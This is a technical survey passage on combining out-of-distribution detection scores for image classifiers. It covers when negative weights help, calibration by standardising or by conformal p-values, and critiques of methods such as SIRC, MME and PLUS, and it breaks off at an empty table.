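Even uncorrelated scores can gain little from being combined if they are weak. Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, consider a marker for ovarian cancer with an AUROC of about 70%, which detects 18.3% of cancers while wrongly flagging 5% of healthy women. Adding an equally good marker, completely uncorrelated with the first, would raise the detection rate to only 27.6%.

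### When subtracting works better than adding

The second score is now weaker, with a separation of 1.2 and an AUROC of 80.2%, while the stronger one stays at 1.5 and 85.6%. The last column gives the best weight for the weaker score when the stronger one has a weight of 1.

| Correlation | AUROC of the plain average | AUROC with the best weights | Weight on the weaker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1% | 91.3% | 0.80 |
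| 0.5 | 86.5% | 86.9% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 84.3% | 85.6% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 83.6% | 86.2% | −0.36 |
| 0.95 | 83.3% | 88.0% | −0.63 |
| 0.99 | 83.1% | 96.2% | −0.91 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the plain average is more than two points worse than the stronger score alone. The best combination subtracts the weaker score and is more than two points better. The sign follows from the weights in $\log L$. The weaker score's weight is proportional to $d_2 - \rho d_1$, so it turns negative when

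$$\rho > \frac{d_2}{d_1},$$

which is 0.8 in this example. The plain average becomes harmful earlier. It falls below the stronger score as soon as $\rho$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + d_2/d_1)^2 - 1$, which here is 0.62. Between 0.62 and 0.8 the weaker score still deserves a small positive weight, but an equal one is too much.

Subtracting the weaker score helps separate the groups, even though that score is higher for ID inputs, because it mostly measures the noise that both scores share. With a weight of −0.625, the subtraction halves the gap between the group means, from 1.5 to 0.75, but reduces the standard deviation by more than half, from 1 to 0.45.

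Suppose two scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are meant to be higher for ID images, but an ID image has scores of 1.0 and 0.5 and an OOD image has scores of 1.2 and 1.2. Both scores rank the OOD image higher, and so does any sum with positive weights. The difference $s_1 - 0.625\, s_2$ ranks the images correctly, with 0.69 for the ID image and 0.45 for the OOD image.

Bansal and Pepe were surprised to find that a poor marker could help so much if it was highly correlated with a good one. They explain that a measurement $X$ can be the sum of an excellent marker $W$, which no one can measure directly, and an unrelated component $Y$. $Y$ alone does not predict the disease, but subtracting it from $X$ gives $W$. For example, $X$ and $Y$ could be a patient's current and earlier levels of a substance, since the change may be informative when neither level is. In OOD detection, the length of the feature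 vector could serve as $Y$ on networks where it separates ID from OOD poorly, since it raises both max-logit and the energy score.

### MSP as a signed combination

The logarithm of MSP is max-logit minus the energy score, so MSP is already a signed combination of two scores that tend to rise and fall together.

On Shin and Kim's ViT-B/16, MSP has a near-OOD AUROC of 73.5%, compared with 68.3% for max-logit and 62.4% for the energy score. By the formula above, the last two figures correspond to separations of about 0.67 and 0.45, so the energy score should have a negative weight when combined with max-logit if their correlation exceeds 0.66. For far-OOD inputs the threshold is about 0.83. The correlation on this network is unpublished, but it is probably above 0.66 and may well be above 0.83, because the two scores differ only by $-\log \text{MSP}$, which is small whenever the classifier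 is confident.

Averaging max-logit and the energy score on this network would gain almost nothing. As their correlation approaches 1, the separation of the average approaches the mean of the two separations, which here corresponds to an AUROC of about 65%. The difference between two highly correlated scores can still be informative. Here that difference determines MSP, which has an AUROC eight points higher than the average, so a researcher who discards the energy score because it nearly duplicates max-logit loses that improvement.

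MSP's weights, however, are fixed at +1 and −1 on the raw scales of max-logit and the energy score, whatever the network. On ResNet-50, these two scores are almost equally good at detecting far-OOD inputs, with a ratio of separations above 0.99. Subtracting one from the other would improve detection only if they were even more correlated, and then only with the right weight. MSP subtracts them regardless, and its AUROC is more than four points below that of either score. Shijo and colleagues found that the better sign for the remaining logits varies from network to network, which fits the same rule.

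### Why a negative weight is fragile

A designer who relies on the difference needs to know the separations and the correlation quite precisely. For example, a weight of −0.625 fitted to separations of 1.5 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.95 will be wrong if one of those values is wrong.

| True situation | Score 1 alone | Plain average | Difference with weight −0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 85.6% | 83.3% | 88.0% |
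| Correlation 0.9 | 85.6% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Correlation 0.8 | 85.6% | 84.3% | 80.2% |
| Both separations 1.5 | 85.6% | 85.9% | 81.1% |
| Separations swapped | 80.2% | 83.3% | 66.0% |

The difference performs worse than score 1 alone if the true correlation is below 0.91, or if the weaker score's AUROC is 82.4% or more instead of 80.2%. The plain average always performs about as well as the scores it combines, but the difference depends on a small gap divided by a small standard deviation, so modest errors in either one change its performance a lot.

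The correlation within the ID data is easier to estimate than the separations. With 5,000 validation images, an estimated correlation of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.001. The separations vary with the kind of OOD input. On Shin and Kim's ResNet-50, for example, max-logit is 13 points ahead of KNN on SSB-hard but nine points behind on Textures. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.7 within each group, the best combination would subtract KNN on SSB-hard and subtract max-logit on Textures, so no fixed pair of weights would be best for both.

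Economists who combine forecasts face the same problem. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that estimates of the theoretically optimal weights tend to contain large errors, and that highly correlated forecast errors can make the underlying covariance estimates quite unstable. One remedy is to forbid negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that this has the same effect as shrinking the estimated covariances. In the two-score example, forbidding negative weights sets the weaker score's weight to zero, as if its correlation with the stronger score were 0.8 instead of 0.95. This prevents the combination from ending up at 66.0%, but also rules out the possible rise to 88.0%.

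OOD researchers mostly avoid negative weights. The theorem in *DUO* allows them, but the detector uses weights of $\gamma$ and $1 - \gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It also sets $\gamma$ from ID data alone, which contain no information about how far each score separates ID from OOD inputs. Shin and Kim add their signal with a fixed weight of +0.5.

Bansal and Pepe tested whether searching all 100 candidate markers for colon cancer, including weak ones, finds better pairs than searching only the ten strongest. The top pair from the wider search did better on test data in only 22% of repetitions when the training set had 70 people, but in 89% when it had 3,500. The 89% is probably too high, because they made the larger dataset by copying the original 140 people 50 times with a little noise, so near-copies of the same person could appear in both training and test data.

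### Skewed scores and unequal correlations

The formula applies even to a score that isn't normal, as long as some increasing function makes it normal in both groups. The designer then has to combine the transformed values instead of the raw ones. For example, top probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 are almost equal, so when raw MSP is added to another score, the difference between them barely changes the sum. Their log-odds are 6.9 and 11.5, so adding log-odds instead preserves the difference.

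Sometimes no single function works for both ID and OOD inputs, for example when a score is skewed only among OOD inputs. The best rule is then generally not a weighted sum, even of transformed scores. Liu, Liu and Halabi, in *A min–max combination of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy*, warn that weights derived for normally distributed data can lose a good deal of efficiency on other data. They add that the likelihood ratio, the theoretical solution, is itself sensitive to hard-to-justify assumptions about the distributions.

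Another problem arises when the correlation between scores differs between ID and OOD inputs, as it did for CORE's two terms on the WideResNet. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* gives Su and Liu's solution for weighted sums, which replaces the shared covariance matrix with the sum of the ID and OOD covariance matrices. If all the standard deviations are 1, this is the same as using the average of the ID and OOD correlations in the formula and in the sign rule.

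If the separations are again 1.5 and 1.2, and the correlation is 0.95 within ID but only 0.5 within OOD, the average correlation is 0.725. This is below the limit of 0.8, so the weaker score should have a positive weight. A designer who looked only at the ID data would instead give it a weight of −0.625 and get an AUROC of 77.7%, almost eight points below that of the stronger score alone. FPR95 would improve, from 55.8% to 49.6%, because the subtraction makes the ID scores cluster tightly and the threshold can be set just below them. When the correlations differ, the weights that are best for AUROC may not be best for FPR95.

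The best weighted sum reaches only 85.7% in this example, but a weighted sum is no longer the best rule. The squared terms in $\log L$ don't cancel, so it is a quadratic function of the scores. The two scores nearly always agree on ID inputs, so a large disagreement in either direction suggests an OOD input, but a weighted sum can only penalise disagreement in one direction.

Bansal and Pepe combined two equally good markers that were uncorrelated in healthy people but had a correlation of 0.8 in patients. The quadratic rule detected 40.0% of the cancers at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 27.6% when the markers were uncorrelated in both groups. When the second marker was useless on its own, a linear rule fitted by logistic regression did worse than the first marker alone.

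The same applies to differences in spread. Sewak and colleagues show that if two scores are correlated and one varies more in one group than in the other, the best rule contains the product of the two scores, even if the correlation is the same in both groups. Unequal spread also means a higher score isn't always better evidence that an input is familiar, as we saw with the remote point in the two-class example, which had a max-logit of 40.

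OOD data are also usually a mixture, so one score may detect odd textures while another detects unfamiliar animals. Bansal and Pepe modelled this as a disease with subtypes, where each of two markers responds to a different subtype and neither responds to the remaining cases. The best rule adds an exponential of each marker. The larger exponential dominates the sum, so the rule works much like flagging a case whenever either marker is high. When the first marker responded to 15% of the cases, the best rule detected 29% of all cases and a linear rule detected 24%, compared with 18.3% for one marker alone.

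## Methods for combining scores and their results

The best weights for two scores depend on how well each one separates ID from OOD inputs, which a designer can't measure without OOD images. Most published methods therefore use ID data to put the scores on a common scale, then combine them with a rule chosen in advance.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Suppose that over a network's ID validation images, max-logit has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 4, while the Mahalanobis score has a mean of −800 and a standard deviation of 200. Max-logit would barely affect a plain sum of the two, because it varies much less. Standardising subtracts each score's ID mean and divides by its ID standard deviation. An image with a max-logit of 9 and a Mahalanobis score of −1,600 then gets −1.5 and −4, which means its scores are 1.5 and 4 standard deviations below their ID means.

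The main alternative is to use ranks. The designer sets aside $n$ ID images for calibration and counts how many of them score no higher than the new image:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration images with a score} \leq s(x)}{n + 1}.$$

If 67 of 999 calibration images have a max-logit of 9 or less, the new image gets a conformal p-value of 0.068. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, it has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less, whatever the shape of the score's distribution.

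P-values and standardised scores differ in how they represent extreme images. With 999 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so Mahalanobis scores of −1,600 and −2,400 may get the same p-value. Standardising keeps them distinct, at −4 and −8, but a score with a long tail can then dominate the sum.

The choice of ID images also affects how much each score influences a sum. Shin and Kim compute the mean and standard deviation only from validation images that the classifier gets right. Misclassified images tend to have a low MSP, so leaving them out reduces the standard deviation of MSP and gives standardised MSP more influence.

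Neither scale indicates whether a score can detect OOD inputs. Standardised random noise has the same ID mean and standard deviation as the best standardised score, and it counts as much in an equal-weight sum.

### Four rules for 28 scores

Novello and colleagues ran the first broad study of combination rules, using 28 scores computed from ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Their four rules can be described using one number per score, $u_k$, which is the share of ID calibration images that score higher than the new image on score $k$. An image with $u_k = 0.99$ looks less familiar on that score than 99% of the ID calibration images.

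**Majority vote.** Each detector flags the image if its $u_k$ exceeds a common level, and the vote flags it if at least half of the detectors do. Ties count as OOD, so with two detectors the vote becomes the "either" rule. Varying the common level traces out the ROC curve, from which the AUROC is computed. Novello and colleagues found that this version did slightly better than requiring all detectors to flag the image, requiring only one to flag it, or counting ties as in-distribution.

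**Empirical joint distribution.** This rule flags a new image if a large share of the calibration images score higher than it on every score. It can disagree with the vote. Suppose two scores are independent within the ID data, and both rules are set to flag 5% of ID images. The vote then flags an image if either $u_k$ is above about 0.975, while the joint rule flags it if the product $u_1 u_2$ is above about 0.70. An image with values of 0.999 and 0.50 is flagged only by the vote, because the product is about 0.50. If the values are 0.90 and 0.90, the product is 0.81, so the joint rule flags the image but the vote does not. The joint rule therefore tends to flag images that are somewhat unusual on both scores, and a typical value on one score can offset an extreme value on the other.

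**Copulas.** Counting becomes unreliable with many scores, because few calibration images exceed the new one on all of them. A copula is a formula that combines the scores' separate distributions into a joint distribution. For pairs, Novello and colleagues used the Frank copula, which has one parameter for how strongly the two scores depend on each other. If each score's distribution has a value of 0.90, the joint distribution has a value between 0.81, if the scores are independent, and 0.90, if they always agree.

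For three or more scores, they also fitted copulas that allow for dependence, but to their surprise the independence copula, a plain product, did better. The best model for each separate score was also the simplest, a uniform distribution, and fitting it by maximum likelihood linearly rescales the calibration scores to run from 0 to 1. The resulting method therefore multiplies linearly rescaled scores and ignores their correlations. A designer can still control how many ID images the detector flags by setting the final threshold on ID data, although a wrong model of the dependence changes which images it flags.

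**Centre-outward quantiles.** With one score, it is obvious which images are more extreme than others. With several scores there is no natural order, so this method constructs one:

1. It places reference points on nested spheres, keeping only the part of each sphere where all coordinates are positive.
2. It matches the calibration images to the reference points so that the total squared distance between their scores and the points is as small as possible.
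3. Each calibration image takes the average radius of the points matched to it. Images near the familiar corner get small radii and unusual ones get large radii.
4. A new image gets the average value of its five nearest calibration images.

The last step is a shortcut that avoids drawing a boundary around all calibration images below a given radius. Novello and colleagues describe that method first, but its computation grows too quickly with the number of scores. With the shortcut, a new image can never get a higher value than the most extreme calibration images, however far away it lies.

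The four rules are designed so that lowering one of an image's scores never turns a flagged image into an accepted one. This rules out negative weights. For example, none of the rules can subtract the energy score from max-logit, even on a network where the difference works better than the sum. They can benefit from that difference only because MSP, which depends only on that difference, is already among the 28 scores.

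The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of the best single score and of each rule. Each rule's entry is the best result from three ways of choosing its members.

| Training data and OOD group | Best single score | Majority vote | Joint distribution | Copulas | Centre-outward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.3 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 96.8 | 96.5 |
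| CIFAR-100, near | 80.4 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 86.6 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.8 | 87.1 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.0 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 95.3 |

The largest gains are 4.5 points on ImageNet-200 near-OOD, 4.1 on CIFAR-100 far-OOD and 3.5 on CIFAR-10 far-OOD. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, combining scores gains almost nothing, and the best pair found for the majority vote was 0.4 points worse than the best single score. Novello and colleagues used OOD validation images from the same datasets as the test images to choose which scores to combine, so these figures are optimistic for a user without such images.

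Averaged over the six rows, the majority vote gains a little over two points and copulas gain 2.7. The majority vote therefore provides most of the benefit without modeling the joint distribution.

The gain on CIFAR-10 far-OOD also gives a rough idea of how correlated the scores are. The copula method's best set there contained KNN, GRAM and ViM, which had AUROCs of 92.7%, 93.2% and 90.4% on their own and 96.8% together. If the scores were normally distributed and the method worked like an equal-weight sum, this gain would require an average conditional correlation of about 0.4. The scores would then be far from redundant, as one might expect given that they measure such different things.

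A score that is weak alone can also help a combination. On ImageNet-200 near-OOD, the copula method's search selected four scores, including ODIN on ASH-altered features, which had an AUROC of only 58.9% alone. The search returns four scores only if together they do better on the validation images than the smaller sets it has tried, so the weak score contributed something on those images.

Novello and colleagues found that combining more than four scores brought negligible improvement and sometimes lowered the AUROC. This is expected when scores are correlated. At an average correlation of 0.4, four equally good scores remove as much noise as 1.8 independent ones, and eight remove as much as 2.1.

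### Combining p-values with a limit on false alarms

*Principled OOD Detection via Multiple Testing* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2023) treats each score as a separate statistical test of whether the image is ID. It turns the scores into conformal p-values and combines them with a Benjamini–Hochberg-type procedure. The scores are Mahalanobis, GRAM and energy, with Mahalanobis and GRAM also computed at several layers. Novello and colleagues describe this work as perhaps the closest to their own.

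The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. For a chosen false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the detector flags the image if, for at least one position $i$,

$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha.$$

With three scores and $\alpha = 5\%$, the limits are 1.67%, 3.33% and 5%. An image with p-values of 3%, 3% and 20% is flagged because the second value is below 3.33%. One value of 3% would not be enough by itself, but one below 1.67% would. The procedure responds both to a single extreme score and to several moderately unusual ones, which the vote and the joint rule each do only in part.

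If the scores are independent within the ID data, the procedure flags a new ID image with a probability of at most $\alpha$. Scores from one network are rarely independent. For arbitrary dependence, the false-alarm rate can in the worst case rise to

$$\alpha \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}\right),$$

which is 9.2% for three scores. Dividing every limit by the sum in brackets restores the guarantee. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli, who analysed this correction in 2001, also showed that certain kinds of positive dependence make it unnecessary.

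The correction can be too strict when the scores mostly agree. If all three scores are copies of one another, their p-values are equal, and the uncorrected procedure flags the image exactly when the shared value is at most 5%, so it needs no correction. The corrected version flags only about 2.7% of ID images and therefore misses more OOD images. With 28 copies, it would flag about 1.3% of ID images.

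A designer with enough ID images can avoid this choice. Any combination of scores, including a sum or a vote, is a single score, so computing its conformal p-value on fresh ID images limits the false-alarm rate to 5% regardless of how the component scores depend on each other. This limit holds on average over possible calibration sets and applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the calibration images. Such procedures do not guarantee that any particular share of OOD images will be caught, because the calibration images contain no information about them.

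### Rejecting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together

A deployed classifier should ideally withhold its prediction on OOD images and on ID images it would misclassify, and a good combined score should therefore detect both. Feature scores may detect OOD images well but help little in finding misclassified ID images, so adding one to MSP can improve OOD detection while making it harder to tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

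Xia and Bouganis (2022) designed SIRC for this task in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. It keeps a softmax score as the main signal and lets a feature score $s_2$ intervene only when that score is unusually low. With MSP as the main signal, the formula is

$$\text{SIRC} = -(1 - \text{MSP}) \left( 1 + e^{-b\,(s_2 - a)} \right).$$

The constants come from ID data alone. If $s_2$ has an ID mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then $a = \mu - 3\sigma$ and $b = 1/\sigma$. The second bracket is therefore close to 1 for typical ID images and grows rapidly for unusual ones:

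| Feature score | Second bracket |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation above the ID mean | 1.02 |
| At the ID mean | 1.05 |
| One below | 1.14 |
| Three below | 2.00 |
| Six below | 21.1 |

The bracket hardly varies across most ID images, so SIRC ranks them almost as MSP does and keeps most of MSP's ability to find mistakes. An ID image with an MSP of 0.50 and a typical feature score gets a SIRC score of −0.52. An OOD image with an MSP of 0.95 and a feature score six standard deviations below the mean gets −1.05, so the detector rejects it before the ID image, even though it would look much safer by MSP alone.

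Multiplication also limits the effect of the feature score. If the OOD image had an MSP of 0.999999, the same feature score would produce a combined score of only −0.00002, and the image would be accepted. SIRC can correct moderately confident errors, but it may miss an OOD image whose MSP is almost 1, even when the feature score strongly indicates that the image is OOD.

### MME and the product of scores

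Rakotoarivony's Multi-Method Ensemble (MME) multiplies several scores for which a higher value means a more familiar input, whereas the copula product multiplies measures of unfamiliarity. In MME, one very low score can bring down the whole product, so a single detector can flag an input as out-of-distribution.

Rakotoarivony defines the product as

$$\text{MME} = e^{E - V} \times \text{fDBD} \times \text{PCA} \times \text{CO}^{+} \times \text{NME}^{+}.$$

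Here $E$ is the energy score after SCALE has altered the features, and $V$ is a term from ViM that is higher for unfamiliar inputs. PCA uses the main directions of the training features to reconstruct the input's features. ViM, fDBD and PCA work on features altered by VRA. VRA caps high activations as ReAct does, suppresses low ones and amplifies those in between.

The two remaining factors come from a simple classifier that picks the class whose mean feature vector is closest. If $d_j$ is the distance to the mean of class $j$ and $T$ is a temperature, the formula for NME⁺ works out to

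$$\text{NME}^{+} = \sum_j e^{(d_j - d_{\min})/T}.$$

It is large when the nearest class mean is much closer than the others. Like softmax, it depends only on differences, so adding the same amount to every distance leaves it unchanged.

CO⁺ doubles the product if the nearest-mean classifier and the ordinary classifier predict the same class. On a ViT, the two classifiers made the same prediction for 90% of ID images but only 43% to 66% of OOD images, depending on the dataset, so agreement alone is a modest OOD detector.

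Rakotoarivony compared MME with 16 existing methods on ImageNet and eight on CIFAR. Each cell in the table gives average FPR95, then AUROC, in per cent. BiT and DenseNet are convolutional networks.

| Network and training data | MME | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| BiT, ImageNet | 27.57 / 94.10 | ASH, 33.19 / 92.94 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 26.14 / 94.28 | VRA, 27.14 / 94.16 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 15.60 / 96.92 | ViM, 16.48 / 96.58 |
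| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.96 / 92.48 | ViM, 38.36 / 90.95 |

MME has the best average in every comparison, but its advantage varies from about one point of FPR95 to more than nine. On the ViT it comes first only on Textures. On Places, its FPR95 is 46.7%, compared with 42.9% for SCALE alone. One entry in the BiT comparison also looks wrong, because ReAct and VRA have identical figures on all four OOD datasets. If VRA's figures are a copying error, the true margin on BiT could be smaller, since VRA was the strongest existing method on the ViT.

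### What the theorem about products proves

Rakotoarivony proved that the gap $V(S)$ between the ID and OOD means is at least as large for the product of the scores as for any single score, assuming that the covariance of two scores is at least as high within ID data as within OOD data.

The proof begins with the mean of a product, which equals the product of the means plus the covariance. Writing $m$ for the means,

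$$V(S_1 S_2) = m_1^{\text{ID}} m_2^{\text{ID}} - m_1^{\text{OOD}} m_2^{\text{OOD}} + \text{Cov}^{\text{ID}} - \text{Cov}^{\text{OOD}}.$$

The assumption means that dropping the two covariances can only lower the right-hand side. Replacing the ID mean of the second score by its OOD mean, which is no higher, lowers it again if the first score has a positive ID mean. This leaves

$$V(S_1 S_2) \geq V(S_1)\, m_2^{\text{OOD}}.$$

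The proof of the theorem requires $m_2^{\text{OOD}}$, the second score's mean on OOD data, to be at least 1. If the mean is smaller, the proof multiplies the score by a constant to make it large enough, on the assumption that scaling does not change a scoring function. Scaling preserves the ranking, but it changes the gap, which is the quantity in the theorem. If the mean is negative, as it is for the Mahalanobis score, no positive constant can raise it to 1.

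The gap can also grow while detection gets worse. Let score 1 be 3 for every ID input and 2 for every OOD input, so that it separates them perfectly. Let score 2 be noise, equal to 1 or 4 with equal probability for any input. All the assumptions hold, since both covariances are zero and the noise has an OOD mean of 2.5. The products are 3 or 12 for ID inputs and 2 or 8 for OOD inputs. The gap rises from 1 to 2.5, as the theorem requires. But an ID input at 3 now ranks below an OOD input at 8, so the AUROC falls from 100% to 75%.

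The covariance assumption seems reasonable. Rakotoarivony checked all 15 pairs of six scores on the ViT, and the ID covariance was higher than the average OOD covariance for every pair. But the theorem does not limit how much the spread of the product can grow.

The case for MME therefore rests on its experiments. On BiT, SCALE with the energy score had the lowest FPR95 of MME's listed components, at 35.9%. The product's FPR95 was more than eight points lower, which is strong evidence that the components complement one another on that network. The evidence is weak on the ViT, where VRA alone was one point worse than the product.

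Taking the logarithm of MME helps explain which ingredients matter:

$$\log \text{MME} = E - V + \log \text{fDBD} + \log \text{PCA} + \log \text{CO}^{+} + \log \text{NME}^{+}.$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with fixed weights, and the method does not standardise the terms. A term with a wide spread, such as $E - V$, can easily dominate the logarithm of a factor that varies little. For example, agreement between the two classifiers adds only $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

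The ablations on the ViT are consistent with this. Using SCALE instead of VRA for the ViM term raised FPR95 from 26.14% to 29.13%, while changing how the features for fDBD, PCA or NME⁺ were altered changed FPR95 by at most 0.06 points. These three terms may therefore contribute little on the ViT, or they may barely depend on the alteration. Removing each term in turn would distinguish these explanations more directly.

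Adding more scores did not help either. With SHE, which compares an input's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class, FPR95 was 26.15%. With NNGuide it was 26.28%, and with GEN it rose to 29.77%. Rakotoarivony notes that functions that bring no new information can make the combination worse.

### Adding a purpose-built signal

Some methods add a new signal designed to complement existing scores. *ExCeL* (Karunanayake, Seneviratne and Chawla, 2023) combines max-logit with a signal from the order of the other classes. When a CIFAR-100 classifier correctly predicts "elephant", for example, "bear" is often among the next few classes. It appears at each of ranks two to four about 8% of the time, compared with about 1% if the order were random.

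ExCeL records these frequencies for every predicted class on the training images. It then gives a large reward to a class that is common at its rank, a small reward if it is slightly more common than chance, a small penalty if it is rarer, and a large penalty if it never appeared there. Adding these up over all ranks gives a new image's rank score. The final score is

$$\alpha \times \text{rank score} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{max-logit},$$

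with $\alpha$ tuned on a validation set.

Doubling all the logits does not change the order of the classes, so the rank score lacks the dependence on feature length that makes most logit scores correlate. In a comparison of 22 detectors by mean rank, ExCeL tied for first with relative Mahalanobis on CIFAR-100 and with GEN on ImageNet-200, but neither of those single scores came first on both datasets.

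PLUS, the method of Shin and Kim, adds the same signal to any detector. Its aim is to find near-OOD images that look ordinary overall but unusual for their predicted class. Computing the signal takes several steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of 6,144 feature directions from the training images and reconstructs each image's length-normalised features from at most 32 of them.
2. For each class, PLUS selects the 16 directions that are most active on its training images. These span a small subspace.
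3. It computes the mean and covariance of the class's training features within that subspace.
4. For a new image, it measures the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of the predicted class, within that class's subspace and with its own covariance. This distance is the signal $z$.

A large $z$ means unfamiliar, so the combined score subtracts it:

$$\frac{s - \mu_s}{\sigma_s} - 0.5\,\frac{z - \mu_z}{\sigma_z}.$$

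The minus sign only reverses the direction of $z$ to match that of $s$. Shin and Kim chose the weight of 0.5 in advance to favour the established score, and used it for every detector, network and dataset.

Averaged over two datasets, near-OOD detection improved in all 126 pairings of detector and network. On the individual datasets, the only decline was 0.23 points, for Mahalanobis++ on NINCO with a Wide ResNet. This consistency is impressive for such a simple rule with no tuning to the network.

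The signal's construction matters as well. Shin and Kim added several versions of it to Mahalanobis++ and measured near-OOD AUROC, in per cent:

| Signal added to Mahalanobis++ | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 74.7 | 78.9 |
| Class's own directions and covariance | 81.2 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| Class's own directions, shared covariance | 80.6 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| Random directions, class's own covariance | 79.6 | 74.5 | 78.5 |

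A signal of the same form with random directions brings no improvement, so not just any second distance will help. The sparse autoencoder is less essential. Taking each class's directions from a principal component analysis of its own features instead did slightly better on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T but 1.5 points worse on ResNet-50.

Far-OOD detection usually improved too. AUROC rose in 321 of 378 combinations of detector, network and far-OOD dataset, and never fell by more than about 1.8 points. The losses were concentrated on Textures, where adding the signal hurt half of the 18 detectors on both ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. On these networks, the signal alone has an AUROC of only 74–78% on Textures, compared with about 89% on iNaturalist, so adding it weakens detectors that already do well on Textures. For example, Mahalanobis++ on ViT-B/16 gained 1.2 points on near-OOD but lost 1.0 on far-OOD.

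### Does PLUS beat its stronger component?

These gains compare the combination with the original detector, so they can be large just because that detector was poor. On Swin-T, adding the signal raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC by 24.3 points, but ASH had started at 46.5%, below chance. A stricter test compares the combinations with the best single detector on the same network:

| Network | Average gain over the original detector | Best single detector | Best combination | Combinations above the best single detector |
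|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 6.5 points | 80.1% | 81.5% | 4 of 18 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8 points | 78.2% | 81.3% | 15 of 18 |
| Swin-T | 6.6 points | 79.7% | 81.6% | 8 of 18 |

By this standard the improvement is real, at 1.4 to 3.2 points of near-OOD AUROC, but much smaller than the average gains suggest. Picking the best combination after seeing the results also inflates this figure slightly. The combination Shin and Kim chose to compare with existing detectors, Mahalanobis++ plus the signal, beats the best single detector by 1.0 point on ViT-B/16, 1.2 on Swin-T and less than 0.1 on ResNet-50.

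When the signal is the stronger component, adding it to another detector can be worse than using it alone, as happens with ASH on far-OOD data. With ViT-B/16, the signal alone reaches about 89% on iNaturalist, while ASH plus the signal reaches only 79.0%. On Textures, the combination reaches 62.7%, more than ten points below the signal alone. GEN plus the signal reaches 95.0% on iNaturalist, which is better than either the signal alone or GEN alone (93.5%).

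For near-OOD, the question is harder to answer, because Shin and Kim's main comparison covers each detector with and without the signal but doesn't compare the combination with the signal alone. In their tests of other weights with Mahalanobis++, near-OOD AUROC levels off at a weight of about 0.5 on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T but keeps rising beyond that on ResNet-50, so the signal may deserve at least as much weight as Mahalanobis++ on ResNet-50. Far-OOD AUROC usually peaks at a weight of about 0.25, so no single weight is best for both.

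Shin and Kim also tested whether adding another detector would help as much as adding the signal. They replaced the signal with one of six strong detectors, including Mahalanobis++, ViM, KNN and GEN, at the same weight of 0.5. On all seven networks, the near-OOD gain, averaged over the original detectors and these partners, was smaller than with the signal. It was 1.9 points instead of 4.8 on ResNet-50, but 2.9 instead of 3.1 on the Wide ResNet. These averages include ASH, which does worse than chance on some transformers, so Mahalanobis++ alone is a fairer comparison. The signal was a better partner than Mahalanobis++ in 98 of 119 cases.

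In the last control, Shin and Kim added the signal to 714 ensembles that already contained two existing detectors. Near-OOD AUROC improved every time, by an average of 1.7 to 5.1 points depending on the network. They conclude that the signal contains information that combining existing detectors does not provide.

The control does not fully support that conclusion. Each two-detector ensemble used fixed weights of 1 and 0.5, regardless of how good its detectors were. If the detector with the larger weight is poor, almost any good score will improve the sum, even one that largely repeats the other detector. A stricter control would add a strong third detector instead of the signal, or choose the best weights for the existing detectors before adding the signal. The 714 improvements do show that the signal is a dependable addition to fixed-weight ensembles of this kind.

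## Choosing which scores to combine, and whether the gain carries over to new data

Twenty-eight scores form 378 pairs, 3,276 triples and 20,475 sets of four. Novello and colleagues report that testing every pair takes only a few hours on an ordinary processor once the scores have been computed. OOD images are harder to get than computing time. AUROC compares ID inputs with OOD inputs, so ranking the pairs requires examples of what the detector should catch, and someone deploying a classifier may have none. Even with examples, the best pair for those images may not be the best for the unfamiliar images that turn up later.

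### Searching among 28 scores

Novello and colleagues compared three search strategies for choosing a set of scores. They ran each search on half of the OOD test images and a quarter of the ID test images, then measured the AUROC of the chosen set on images not used in the search.

The simplest strategy tries all 378 pairs and keeps the best.

Sensitivity analysis draws 1,000 random sets of at most four scores and labels a set "good" if its AUROC exceeds a chosen percentile. A logistic regression then predicts the label from which scores the set contains, and scores with large coefficients tend to appear in good sets. Because the regression gives each score a single coefficient, it can't account for two scores being near-copies, where a set needs only one of them.

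Beam search starts from the three best single scores. It adds every other score to each of them, keeps the three best pairs, extends those to triples in the same way, and stops at four scores. This takes at most 234 evaluations instead of more than 24,000, but it never evaluates a pair whose members both rank below third on their own.

The table gives AUROC, in per cent, when copulas combine the chosen scores. The last column lists the set that beam search selected.

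| Training data and OOD group | Best single score | Best pair | Sensitivity analysis | Beam search | Members from beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
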